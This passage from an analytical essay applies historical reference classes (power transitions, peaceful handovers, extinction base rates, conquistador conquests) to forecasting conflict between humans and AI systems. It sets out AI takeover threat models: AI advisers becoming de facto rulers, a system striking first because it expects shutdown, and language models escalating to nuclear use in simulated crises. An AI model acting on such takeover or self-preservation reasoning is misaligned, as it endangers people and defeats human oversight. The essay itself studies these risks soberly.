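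Chadefaux asks why a rising power doesn't solve the commitment problem by limiting its own growth. In a version of the model where the two sides can bargain over the sources of power as well as territory, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. The rising side can give up enough weapons now that the other side doesn't have to trust it later.

States have made such deals. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held France's navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited five navies, especially the fast-growing American one, which gave up 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that many rising powers restrain themselves without a treaty, so historians rarely see a power shift to record. If so, that is another reason the war counts overstate the danger.

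The solution fails under conditions that may well apply to AI. A state cannot hand over knowledge or experience, or give up half of a first nuclear weapon. Concessions to one rival also weaken it against others, and a later government may abandon those concessions. An AI system could face rival AI systems, and its developers could replace it with a successor that had different goals. If AI systems improved in sudden jumps, it would be hard to choose a limit that reassured humans without leaving the AI systems at their mercy.

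Chadefaux argues that skill and knowledge usually need material resources to become military power. AI systems need chips and electricity, which they and humans could bargain over. Such bargains would shift power, and Goldstein treats this as mainly an obstacle. That seems too pessimistic, because agreements that change future power are the kind that can prevent war.

### Could AI make promises enforceable?

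AI might also weaken the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. Inside a country, people sign contracts with strangers because courts can punish whoever breaks them. Rival states have no court with that power over them, and a suitable AI system might take on that role.

Two governments could, for instance, give an AI system control of certain weapons and build it to follow rules that neither government could change alone. They could train it together and examine each other's systems for hidden instructions. Imperfect checks could be enough, since each government would only need to prefer the deal to a war or to falling hopelessly behind. In the two-round example, an enforceable promise of half the later stakes would make peace worth 1.5 to the declining side, compared with 1.44 for war. An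 early agreement on a few weapons might lead to broader ones.

But progress in AI would also speed up the power shifts that make promises hard to trust. Higher stakes give governments more reason to negotiate but also more reason to fear ending up with nothing, and a frightened government may attack before a deal is ready. The argument therefore holds only if the means of enforcement arrive before the most dangerous shift, and there is little evidence about which will come first. Verification would also be difficult, because engineers can't yet reliably predict how a model will behave from its internal numbers, and one government might secretly sabotage a jointly trained system.

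The proposal has a more basic problem when applied to humans and AI systems, because the enforcer would itself be an AI system with control over weapons. Unless humans had good reason to trust it, they would be giving military power to a possible opponent, and if they had such a reason, they would already have solved much of the problem that makes them fear AI. The idea is more promising for rivalry between states, where both governments might trust a system that neither controls. Even then, the terms would reflect which government was stronger at signing and might be very hard to change later.

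### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI systems behave when power shifts. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the opponent's cities.

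In two of the seven scenarios, one state is a rising challenger and the other is a declining leader. Payne reports strong support for power transition theory in these games. The aggressors escalated faster than in other scenarios, and the declining leaders explained that they could not risk looking weak. In all of these games, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted or an opportunity passed.

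The instructions had already given the models much of this reasoning. They told the declining leader that backing down would set off challenges around the world, and told the rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order. Payne counts remarks that "this opportunity may not come again" as evidence for the theory, but when Claude made one of these remarks, it attributed the idea to the scenario. The models had also learned from a lot of writing about strategy, so they may just have recognised the kind of story they were given.

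Payne replies that the historical framing did not determine what the models did, because they behaved very differently under the same framing. In games without a deadline, for example, Claude won every time and GPT-5.2 lost every time. This is a good answer to the charge that the models merely acted out the Cold War. It is much less convincing as a defense of Payne's evidence for power transition theory, because the reasoning Payne cites appeared in every relevant game and so did not vary between models. That evidence also comes from at most six games.

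A better test would give models the numbers from Fearon's model and change only $p_2$, the rival's future chance of winning. If the models kept the peace when $p_2$ was 0.5 and attacked when it was 0.9, without any text about decline or lost opportunities, they would show more than familiarity with the theory. But the source of the behaviour may not matter much to a forecaster, since an AI system that attacks because it has read that declining powers attack is still dangerous.

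No model chose any of the eight concession options in any game, even when it was losing. Bargains depend on concessions, so this would be worrying if it held more widely. However, the rules rewarded players for gaining territory and gave them no way to negotiate a division of it. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, where it was also far more willing to use nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that a side fights when it expects no later chance to recover, but Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate.

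The models played human leaders in a fictional dispute between states. They had no stake in the outcome, and the games did not involve their own power relative to humans. The differences between the models are probably the most useful result for forecasting a human–AI conflict, because they are evidence against treating "AI" as one player with one strategy.

### The race between states

The power-shift argument needs the least adjustment when the rivals are the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues argue that governments will struggle to measure how AI changes the balance of power, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they could win. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's computer networks beforehand.

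In the model, nuclear weapons strongly deter preventive war. When both rounds count equally ($\delta=1$), no power shift, however large, leads to war if fighting would destroy at least half of the stakes. The declining side could then expect at most 1 from fighting, and a large enough concession now would give it as much. But if the later round counts for nine times as much as the first, a war must destroy at least 90% of the stakes to rule out a preventive attack. A government that believed the winner of an AI race would dominate the world indefinitely might therefore accept a risk of nuclear war that it would refuse in an ordinary dispute. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States ran such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis.

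AI could also reduce the losses a government expects from a war. Some analysts worry that it will find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences reliable enough to stop a nuclear attack. Fearon doubts this and argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues point out that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

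Rendall and colleagues extend the same reasoning to humans and AI. If people feared that an AI system was about to gain the upper hand, and the system expected them to shut it down, each might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. As for the two governments, however, Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. They think this talk could itself push China into racing.

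## Power transitions that stayed peaceful

If rivals nearly always have some deal that both prefer to war, the peaceful transitions should show what such deals look like. Harvard's file contains four of them. In *Safe Passage*, the political scientist Schake (2017) accepts only one in all of history, the shift from British to American leadership. Her test is stricter than Harvard's because she counts only changes of hegemon, the state that sets and enforces the rules of the international order.

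Peaceful transitions alone can't be used to estimate how often transitions lead to war, because a sample that excludes wars gives a rate of zero however dangerous transitions are. They can suggest conditions that favour peace, but a condition is evidence only if it was rarer in the transitions that led to war. Suppose all four peaceful cases in the Harvard file had some feature, and six of the twelve wars had it too. Four of the ten cases with the feature would then be peaceful, so finding it in a new case would raise the chance of peace from 25% to 40%. If all twelve wars had the feature, the chance would stay at 25%.

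### How Britain gave way to the United States

In 1895 the United States came close to war with Britain, the world's strongest naval power, over a South American boundary. Britain and Venezuela had disputed the line, near the Orinoco river, for about 45 years. An American lobbyist working for Venezuela wrote newspaper articles accusing President Grover Cleveland of neglecting the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of opposing European colonisation in the Western Hemisphere. Cleveland's secretary of state then sent London a 12,000-word demand. Schake says in Nelson's interview *Bow to the Hegemon* that the British first ignored the demand and later replied that they controlled more of North America than the United States did. Congress backed Cleveland unanimously, although the American squadron in the Caribbean had only six ships.

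Within six months Britain gave way. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, declared that nobody supported the Monroe Doctrine more than the British government. When the United States fought Spain three years later, Britain was officially neutral but took the American side. Schake recounted these events in a talk, the Henry Jackson Society's *Safe Passage* (2018), and said that war between the two countries was never in question again after 1895.

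Schake credits the public in Britain and the United States for the peace. In 1895, 354 members of Parliament signed an open letter urging arbitration, American newspapers organised a letter-writing campaign, and the Prince of Wales wrote that a war would be fratricide. Britain had been giving more of its people the vote, while the United States, after conquering the West, had begun to think of itself as an empire. The two countries now resembled each other more than they resembled any other country, and Schake argues that this "sense of sameness" gave politicians room to compromise.

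Britain had other worries too. Germany and Japan were rising at the same time, and the United States looked like the safest of the three. Railways were letting Russia move troops toward Afghanistan by land, where the Royal Navy couldn't stop them. Conceding a boundary in Venezuela was a minor loss for a government with these problems.

Britain had behaved very differently fifty years earlier, when President James Polk claimed all of the Oregon territory, which Britain and the United States held jointly. Britain marched soldiers west from Ontario and began assembling a fleet to bombard American cities, and Polk backed down. By 1895 the two societies had become more alike, but Britain had also acquired more dangerous rivals. Because both changes happened over the same period, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the change in Britain's behavior.

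*Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review essay on this book and three others, finds Schake's explanation unconvincing. It points out that the book offers no evidence from British archives that shared values decided anything, and that ministers may simply have thought the stakes too small for a war. The quarrels took place in the Western Hemisphere, far from Britain's own defences, whereas European great powers usually fought near their borders and for their survival. This is a serious objection, because Britain did not accommodate the rising power closer to home. It launched its first Dreadnought battleship in 1906 and raised its naval budget every year until the First World War. (Germany was also less like Britain politically, so Schake could claim this contrast too.)

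The concessions did not end with Venezuela. During the First World War, a British government study concluded that Washington could force Britain to give up fighting if it chose. Schake, in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, calls the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 a triumph for America. In the 2018 talk, Schake added that every other participant won some special exemption and Britain did not. So Britain avoided war with its rival and ended up living under its rival's rules. (Whether a peaceful displacement of this kind would count as a takeover is a separate matter.)

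Concessions bring peace only if the rising power eventually stops demanding more. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Ja Ian Chong summarises Chan's advice that the United States should make concessions to China, for example by reducing its support for Taiwan. This advice depends on Chan's judgement that Beijing is not inclined to aggression. A forecaster applying the British example to AI would need a similar judgement about AI systems' goals, and Goldstein expects these systems to keep seeking more.

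### The Cold War and a reunited Germany

The Cold War stayed peaceful even though the two sides shared almost no values and made few concessions. Porter (2022), in *Thucydides Lives in Asia*, argues that some power transitions lead to cold wars instead of major wars, with standoffs in which both sides knowingly risk a major war. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, notes that the United States considered a preventive war between 1949 and 1954. Recording the outcome only as "no war" therefore leaves out much of the danger, and a single case can't show how much of that outcome was luck.

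When the Soviet Union declined in the 1980s, the United States pressed its advantage but did not attack. The Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* explains the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson's theory that a rising state's treatment of a declining one depends on whether the declining state is useful to it and can still defend itself. In this theory, rising states are more cautious toward declining states with strong defences. The Soviet Union still had its nuclear weapons, and *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* adds that it was collapsing without any help.

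German reunification is a weaker example. Schake objects that Britain, France and Germany all relied on the United States for their security, so the hegemon did not change. At most, the case suggests that countries can shift in rank safely when a much stronger country protects all of them, and humans and AI systems have no such protector.

### Great powers in decline

The Harvard team looked for threats to a leading power, while Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent looked for great powers that had declined. Their paper *Graceful Decline?* (2011) compares eighteen cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870. A case qualified if a great power lost a place in the ranking by share of world output and the change lasted at least five years.

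Most of these states retrenched, meaning they cut their commitments to fit their reduced means. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary of the study, puts the number at 11 to 15 of the eighteen. Declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8% over five years, while other great powers added 2.1%. They were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Of the fifteen that may have retrenched, six later regained their old rank, while none of the other three states did.

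War broke out near the change of rank in one to four of the eighteen cases (6–22%). Chance can't easily explain the gap between this and the 75% war rate in Harvard's file. Even with four wars, the 95% Wilson interval is 9–45%, entirely below Harvard's 51–90%. The choice of period doesn't explain the gap either, since war broke out in five of Harvard's eight cases from 1870 onward.

Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. MacDonald and Parent included any drop in the ranking, and looked for wars only around the time of the change. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018), a review of their later book, objects that it matters little to a country whether its economy is the third or fifth largest, but matters a great deal whether it is first, because the leading state writes the rules. The review also notes that Britain is the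 declining power in six of the book's sixteen cases and Germany the rising power in eight. The low rate of war may partly reflect Britain's skill at making the most of a weak position.

Zelikow criticizes the reliance on GDP. By that measure, neither the United States nor China has ever declined, not even China during the famine of 1958–62, and the data also miss Germany's fear in 1914 of falling behind Russia. As the German example shows, starting from countries that lost rank will miss some preventive wars, because a government that fights to prevent its decline attacks before it has lost its rank and may never lose it if it wins. Starting from famous rivalries instead misses some quiet transitions.

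Zelikow still accepts the main conclusion. He thinks a list three times as long, built from the moments when governments debated their own decline, would support it. But the extra cases would be more mixed. China attacked India and broke with Moscow during the famine, but made peace with Washington after the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution.

MacDonald and Parent also found that the faster a state fell, the more it retrenched. This may be compatible with the bargaining model, in which a fast shift makes war more likely. The model concerns a state that expects to fall but could still win a war today, while the study measures how states behaved around an actual fall, when some had already missed that chance. The model's situation is the relevant one for forecasts about AI as long as humans remain stronger.

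*Beyond Theoretical Determinism* points out two limits in MacDonald and Parent's findings. States in first place find it hard to retrench, and states retrench more readily when an ally can take over some of the burden. Both limits weaken the hope that humanity would adjust to AI as gracefully as Britain adjusted to its rivals, because humans hold first place and have no such ally.

### East Asia's long peace

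All of Harvard's early cases come from Europe and its borders. In *Beyond Power Transitions*, Ma and Kang studied the rise and fall of East Asian powers over 1,500 years and reached different conclusions. Kang told ChinaTalk that nobody who began with Asian history would have invented a theory of power transitions. China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam seldom fought one another over territory. China and Vietnam first negotiated their border in 1084, and it is in the same place today.

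Kang attributes the peace among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam to a "common conjecture", a shared understanding of what mattered and how to settle disputes. Officials in all four countries used Chinese characters, and the three smaller states modelled their governments on China's. Those states accepted a lower rank than China and kept their independence.

The usual reply is that China was too strong to challenge. Porter, drawing on the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang, argues that China's neighbours deferred to it because they were within its reach and had no rival power to ally with. The Timurid Empire, which was farther away and more powerful, did resist. China also kept its tributaries obedient by cutting off trade and threatening to annihilate them. When the interviewer at ChinaTalk made a similar point, Kang agreed that Asia had one massive power surrounded by small ones.

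That concession matters because Organski and Kugler expected peace when one country is far ahead of the rest. A long peace under Chinese dominance supports their theory but is little evidence of what happens when the leader loses its lead. The JNU IR Society's *Understanding Power Transitions in Asia and Eurocentrism in International Relations Theory* (2022) makes a related point, criticizing an earlier article by Kang and Ma for confusing power transition theory with the balance-of-power theory that Organski rejected.

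Scholars disagree about whether a shift in power led to the region's largest war of the period. In 1592 Japan invaded Korea on the way to China, with 300,000 troops and 700 ships by Kang's estimate. Kang and Ma stress that Japan was much weaker than China and attacked for reasons of status, trade and domestic politics. Porter replies that Japan had just been unified after long civil wars, while China was short of money and busy with pirates and Mongol rebellions, so power had shifted even if China was still ahead. If Porter is right, the war fits the fear of a narrowing gap better than it fits Organski and Kugler's rule that war comes near parity.

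Kang and Ma are more persuasive about how ruling powers fall. Nearly every Chinese dynasty collapsed from internal causes. Rebellion brought down the Ming in 1644, and the Manchus then took power. Even the Mongol conquest of the Song dynasty in the thirteenth century began with bad decisions at court. The Song had about 50 million people and the Mongols perhaps one million, but Song leaders were so intent on recovering lost northern lands that at one point they tried to use the Mongols as allies. Governments that see AI mainly as a weapon against each other could make a similar mistake. Counting wars between rising and ruling powers is a poor way to detect this danger, because the decisive errors came before the war.

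### Handovers within a state

Power often changes hands peacefully inside democracies. If forecasters counted every election a government lost as a power transition, the rate of war would be close to zero, and they might conclude that transfers of power are very safe.

Elections belong to a different class because they have enforceable rules. A defeated president who refuses to leave faces courts, police and soldiers who answer to the office rather than its holder. The loser also keeps most of what matters, including property, personal safety and the chance to win next time. A working constitution constrains the winner, whereas in Fearon's model a declining side fights because nothing will constrain its rival later.

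Without such rules, handovers inside a state can be as dangerous as those between states. VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* reports that in the late Tang dynasty, around the ninth century, the chance that members of the elite would depose an emperor rose to almost 50%. That chance fell sharply from the Song dynasty onward because emperors had gained the upper hand over the elite, not because a constitution protected them. Similarly, China's neighbours kept the peace because they could not win a war.

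Extending the vote to more people is a closer comparison for AI than holding an election, because the change is usually permanent. When Britain gave more men the vote in the nineteenth century, existing voters gave lasting power to a larger group that could outvote them. The existing voters kept their votes and property, and the new voters needed the same courts and food supply as everyone else. AI systems can be copied, so a rule of one vote per system could put humans in the minority within days. Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems a place in democratic institutions would need a different rule that humans could still enforce after AI systems had become stronger.

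### Which conditions could hold for humans and AI

The peaceful cases suggest six conditions that might have helped keep the peace. For five of these conditions, the Harvard file also includes a war between rivals who met the same condition.

| Condition | Peaceful transition | War despite the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Britain and the United States | United States and Japan, 1941 |
| Shared values | Britain and the United States | France and the Hapsburgs, both Catholic monarchies |
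| Nuclear deterrence | United States and the Soviet Union | None |
| Common enemy | Britain and the United States, facing Germany | France and the Hapsburgs in 1521, before France turned to the Ottomans for an alliance |
| Gains from trade | Germany, Britain and France in the 1990s | Britain and Germany, 1914 |
| Trusted institution | Portugal and Spain, under the pope | France and the Hapsburgs, under the pope |

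Nuclear deterrence has the best record of keeping peace, but only two of the sixteen cases come from the nuclear age. None of the other conditions guarantees peace, and four peaceful cases are too few to measure how much each condition helps.

No comparable distance separates humans from AI systems. The systems run in data centres close to human cities, and companies are building them into the networks people depend on. Goldstein's idea of giving AI systems their own territory would create some distance, but the systems would be much less useful there, so few companies would want to send them.

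Something like deterrence could hold for a while, because AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs. As long as people supply these, an AI system that attacked humanity would damage itself. By Shifrinson's reasoning, a rising AI would also treat humans more carefully while they could still defend themselves. But the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons until it dissolved, whereas human leverage over AI would shrink as machines took over mining, manufacturing and maintenance.

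Gains from trade would weaken in the same way. Two sides can profit from trade even if one is better at everything, so AI systems might still find it worthwhile to hire people. But people might not earn enough to live on, and a much stronger AI might take what it could otherwise buy.

Humanity as a whole and AI systems as a whole have no common enemy, but particular groups of them might, such as a government and its AI systems facing another government and its AI systems. Shifrinson argues that a rising state may even support a declining one that is useful against a third power, so competing AI systems could have reasons to protect their human partners. Such alliances would make a single war of humans against AI less likely, but they could also draw more parties into any wars that did occur, as Wan thinks alliances have done among states.

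Developers could try to build shared values between humans and AI. AI companies train their systems on human writing and reward the behaviour they prefer, an advantage no ruling power has had. Britain, for example, could not choose what Americans wanted. Korean envoys to China offer a faint precedent. According to a historian quoted by ChinaTalk, they kept telling emperors that a truly moral empire would behave as Korea wished. Korea survived beside a far stronger neighbour, though its distance from the Chinese capital and its low value as a conquest may have helped at least as much as the envoys' appeals.

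Checking whether the values are really shared is harder. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* discusses the work of Stacie Goddard, who argues that ruling powers accommodate a rising power when its leaders justify their aims in terms of the existing rules. Bismarck did this when Prussia occupied Schleswig-Holstein in 1864, and the other great powers did not intervene. Within seven years Prussia had defeated Austria and France. Hitler, too, appealed to accepted principles until 1938, and Britain appeased him. Reassuring language has preceded both peace and war, so similar language from an AI system would be weak evidence of its intentions, especially if its developers had trained it to sound agreeable.

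Trusted institutions could also be built to mediate between humans and AI systems, as the papacy once did between Catholic monarchs. In 1493 Pope Alexander VI drew a line dividing the new lands between Spain and Portugal. Portugal rejected it as unfair, but the two crowns bargained instead of fighting and moved the line west the following year. The Belfer Center gives much of the credit to the threat of excommunication, which would have damaged any Catholic monarch's legitimacy. A generation later the papacy could not restrain France and the Hapsburgs. Pope Clement VII joined the French side, and in 1527 the Hapsburg emperor's army sacked Rome and took him prisoner. An institution mediating between humans and AI systems would need to control something both sides needed, and keep control of it even after one side became strong enough to attack the institution.

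## Other historical comparisons for humans and AI

The rivals discussed so far were all groups of people of roughly equal intelligence. Some forecasters accept the outside view but think history offers closer matches for AI than rival states. They look at what happened to animals when humans arrived, to empires when small groups of foreigners landed, and to rulers whose trained servants became stronger than they were. These cases resemble AI more closely in some ways, but most lack a record of similar situations in which no takeover followed.

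### Six classes of past events

Freitas-Groff made the most thorough attempt to turn such comparisons into numbers in 2023. He used six reference classes to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources now available to people such AI will control.

The arrival of a much more intelligent species gives evidence on both questions, because biologists can measure how many other species died out and how much land the newcomer took. Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, supernovas and engineered pandemics, suggest how hard it is to kill everyone. Governments and companies combine many minds, so they are in a sense more intelligent than any individual, and their share of spending, jobs and assets suggests how much such an entity ends up controlling. Past inventions include many that people at the time might have feared. The remaining classes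 are existing AI systems and consumer products. Freitas-Groff used a database of accidents and forecasts of automation for the AI systems. Consumer products sometimes turn out to have dangerous defects.

The six comparisons do not include wars between states. A count of wars would need a further step to fit the exercise anyway, because it measures neither extinction nor control.

| Class | Extinction within 50 years: average (range) | Share of control within 50 years: average (range) |
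|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | 6.7% (0–67%) | 6.0% (near 0–50%) |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% (0–0.06%) | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% (5–50%) |
| Past inventions | 3.9% (0.6–6.3%) | 14% (1–18%) |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% (0–0.1%) | 31% (34–69%) |
| Product defects | 2.3% (near 0–59%) | – |

(The 31% for existing AI systems can't be an ordinary average, because it lies below the bottom of its own range. Freitas-Groff lists seven estimates for this class, all above 50%.)

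Some of these figures depend mostly on what Freitas-Groff counted as a bad outcome. The highest figure for products, 59%, is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years. The lowest, about two in ten billion, is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from defective meat. Freitas-Groff considers product defects and existing AI systems the least informative of the classes.

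The class of past inventions has a different weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends entirely on how many harmless ones the forecaster counts. Freitas-Groff starts from the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an imaginary case of each outcome. After $n$ threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1} = \frac{1}{2n+2}.$$

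Freitas-Groff gets 5% by grouping threatening inventions into broad categories, which implies nine categories, and 0.6% by counting each invention separately, which implies about eighty inventions. Both counts cover the same history of technology. Nine harmless categories are also weak evidence of safety, because humanity would have survived all nine about 1% of the time even if each had carried a 40% risk, and nobody would be alive to record an invention that killed everyone.

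Forecasts also depend on whether AI counts as one trial or many. By Freitas-Groff's count, about 11% of major AI companies had been involved in a "critical" incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious national disruption. If nine companies each run that risk independently, the chance of at least one such incident is $1-(8/9)^9$, or 65%. Freitas-Groff found that treating every company, patent or publication as a separate source of danger raised the estimated extinction risk by a factor of ten to a hundred.

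### Weights and averages

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the other four. These weights are based on intuition, and the spreadsheet is public so that readers can substitute their own.

The averages for extinction, 0.03% and 4%, look like the two ends of an uncertain estimate, but they are two kinds of average of the same numbers. The 4% is an ordinary weighted average. The 0.03% is a geometric mean of the odds, which for two equally weighted estimates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is the $p$ that satisfies

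$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\times\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}}.$$

If one class gives 50% and another gives 0.11%, the ordinary average is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. A single very low estimate greatly lowers the geometric mean but hardly affects the ordinary average.

A forecaster who is unsure which reference class is right should probably use the ordinary average. The rules of probability require it if the weights are the probabilities that each class is correct. On that reading, Freitas-Groff's data support a starting figure of about 4% for extinction, and the 0.03% figure can be set aside.

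An assumption about speed matters nearly as much. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out most of the animals they drove to extinction. In the estimates based on humans, Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to AI being equally slow, which would mean almost no effect within fifty years. The other half goes to AI performing as much computation in those fifty years as all human brains have so far, and having the full effect. This halves the estimates. The assumption is a judgement about how AI works, so the inside view enters the calculation even after the reference classes are chosen.

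By varying such choices, Freitas-Groff gets estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AI control of human resources. In reply to a comment, Freitas-Groff explained that the second range estimates how much of the future will depend on what AI systems do, and that people might still decide what the systems do. It is therefore not a probability of takeover, though readers can easily mistake it for one. Asked about lost autonomy, Freitas-Groff guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future. That figure is closer to takeover in the sense of control against the will of humans, but it is a rough midpoint between the extinction and control figures and was not derived from any class of past events.

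### Mammoths, apes and lemurs

The species class has the most weight and the widest range, so the result depends heavily on how Freitas-Groff defined it. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths) died out after humans reached their part of the world. A forecaster could take 50% as the chance that a species dies out when a much more intelligent one appears.

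But other intelligent species have evolved too. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions. Averaged over all eight, the rate is 50% ÷ 8, or about 6%. Averaged over the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 50% ÷ 450, or about 0.1%.

| Who counts as a newly intelligent species | Share of megafauna species lost per arrival |
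|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The 8 great apes | 6.25% |
| The 450 primates | 0.11% |

The number of dead mammoths is the same in every row, but the estimate varies by a factor of 450 depending on which living animals are considered intelligent enough to include in the class. For comparison, choosing between a strict and a loose reading of the Belfer Center's criteria changed the rate of war by less than thirty percentage points.

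The row for all primates is the least plausible, because most primates are monkeys, lemurs and their relatives, and few people would consider a new lemur species a superior intelligence. The choice between 50% and 6% is harder. Averaging over the great apes makes sense if the question is what happens when a moderately clever animal appears. But forecasts of AI takeover usually concern systems that can out-plan every existing competitor, and only humans have done that. Freitas-Groff notes that the harmlessness of other apes suggests humans are a special case, but also that humans are the most intelligent species, which could mean that a superintelligent AI would be worse.

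Even the 50% comes from a single takeover of the planet by a far more intelligent species, so the extinctions are not independent trials. The differences between continents may be more useful than the total. In Africa and Eurasia, where many large animals had evolved alongside humans, people apparently killed off 11–26% of megafauna species. The losses were 62–80% in the Americas and Australia, which humans reached suddenly. Freitas-Groff takes this as a parallel to the worry that AI will be more dangerous if its abilities grow quickly.

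Mammoths also competed with humans much less directly than other kinds of human did. A commenter suggested that people facing AI may resemble Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens*, because the two sides want more of the same things. Freitas-Groff found that perhaps one of about 18 other species in the human genus died out because of *Homo sapiens*. Climate change or interbreeding probably accounts for most of the rest. One in 18 is about 6%, close to the great-ape figure, but Freitas-Groff left it out because the causes of the extinctions are so uncertain.

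The measure of control depends just as much on definitions. Humans use about half of the world's land, but people and their livestock make up only about 0.016% of all living matter by weight. An economist would probably measure control by land and an ecologist might measure it by living matter, so their estimates of how much humans have taken over would differ by a factor of about 3,000.

### Estimates since 2023

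Most estimates published since then come from opinion rather than counts of past cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, notes that there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that estimates rest on theoretical arguments and expert judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no precedents "or even close analogies" to draw on. It cites an estimate from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three of those five percentage points.

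*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, taken from a survey of AI researchers. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, although it widened their uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk. Language models learn from what people write, including about AI risk, so their 10% estimate is not independent of the human estimates and adds little to them.

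In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe such figures as speculation disguised by numbers. Freitas-Groff's range partly supports their complaint, since a government might reasonably respond very differently to a risk of 1 in 6 than to one of 1 in 10,000. Still, an estimate from reference classes has an advantage over a poll, because a critic can see which comparison produced it and dispute that comparison.

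### Small forces that conquered empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He is responding to people who think it would need that much strength, and who therefore doubt that a system starting in a single laboratory with almost no resources could take over.

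Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 people. When Cortés captured it two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting, and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men when he captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannon than he had.

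Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a modest advantage in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large region, even if the force knows little about the region and is fighting within its own ranks. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. Applying this to AI, Kokotajlo imagines a struggle between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers because enough people obey them to put down anyone who doesn't.

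Cortés and Pizarro started with small forces and gained power by using their opponents' own institutions, as an AI system might. In Harvard's sixteen cases, the rising power was already large when the danger came. The conquests also show how takeover can proceed by means other than open war, since much of what Cortés and Pizarro achieved came from alliances, hostages and broken promises.

Readers objected that European diseases were the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, and that it killed his allies too. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. This answer is good for Afonso and fairly good for Cortés, but weaker for Pizarro, who arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo allows that, if disease did matter, the conquests would show what a small group with a moderate advantage can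 do in a time of chaos. That would still be relevant to AI if its arrival disrupted economies and governments.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. The Aztecs had not built the Spaniards, could not examine their plans, and did not supply the food and weapons that Spain sent. People build AI systems, examine their plans, and supply the resources they run on. But AI systems can also be copied, an advantage Cortés did not have.

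Kokotajlo rejects the charge of cherry-picking, arguing that three great conquerors from one small region in one generation are unlikely to be a coincidence. Before finding Afonso, Kokotajlo had also predicted that a third example would exist. This was a small but real test of the idea that Iberian explorers of the period had some general advantage, but it did not test how often they won, because someone who searches for successful conquerors will find only those.

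In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, and Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, four of whom reached Mexico alive. Afonso also had failures, including a 1513 attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea.

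If the guess is right, Cortés and Pizarro were the two successes among 8 to 14 expeditions, a rate of 14–25%. But most of the failed expeditions never found an empire to conquer. Among expeditions in the Americas that did meet a large empire, the rate is 2 out of 2. An AI system would start out surrounded by the civilisation it might take over, which is a reason to use the narrower class. Still, two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 34% by the Wilson formula, and even that figure depends on treating them as independent, although Pizarro's strategy closely resembled the one Cortés had used a decade earlier.

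### Servants who seized power

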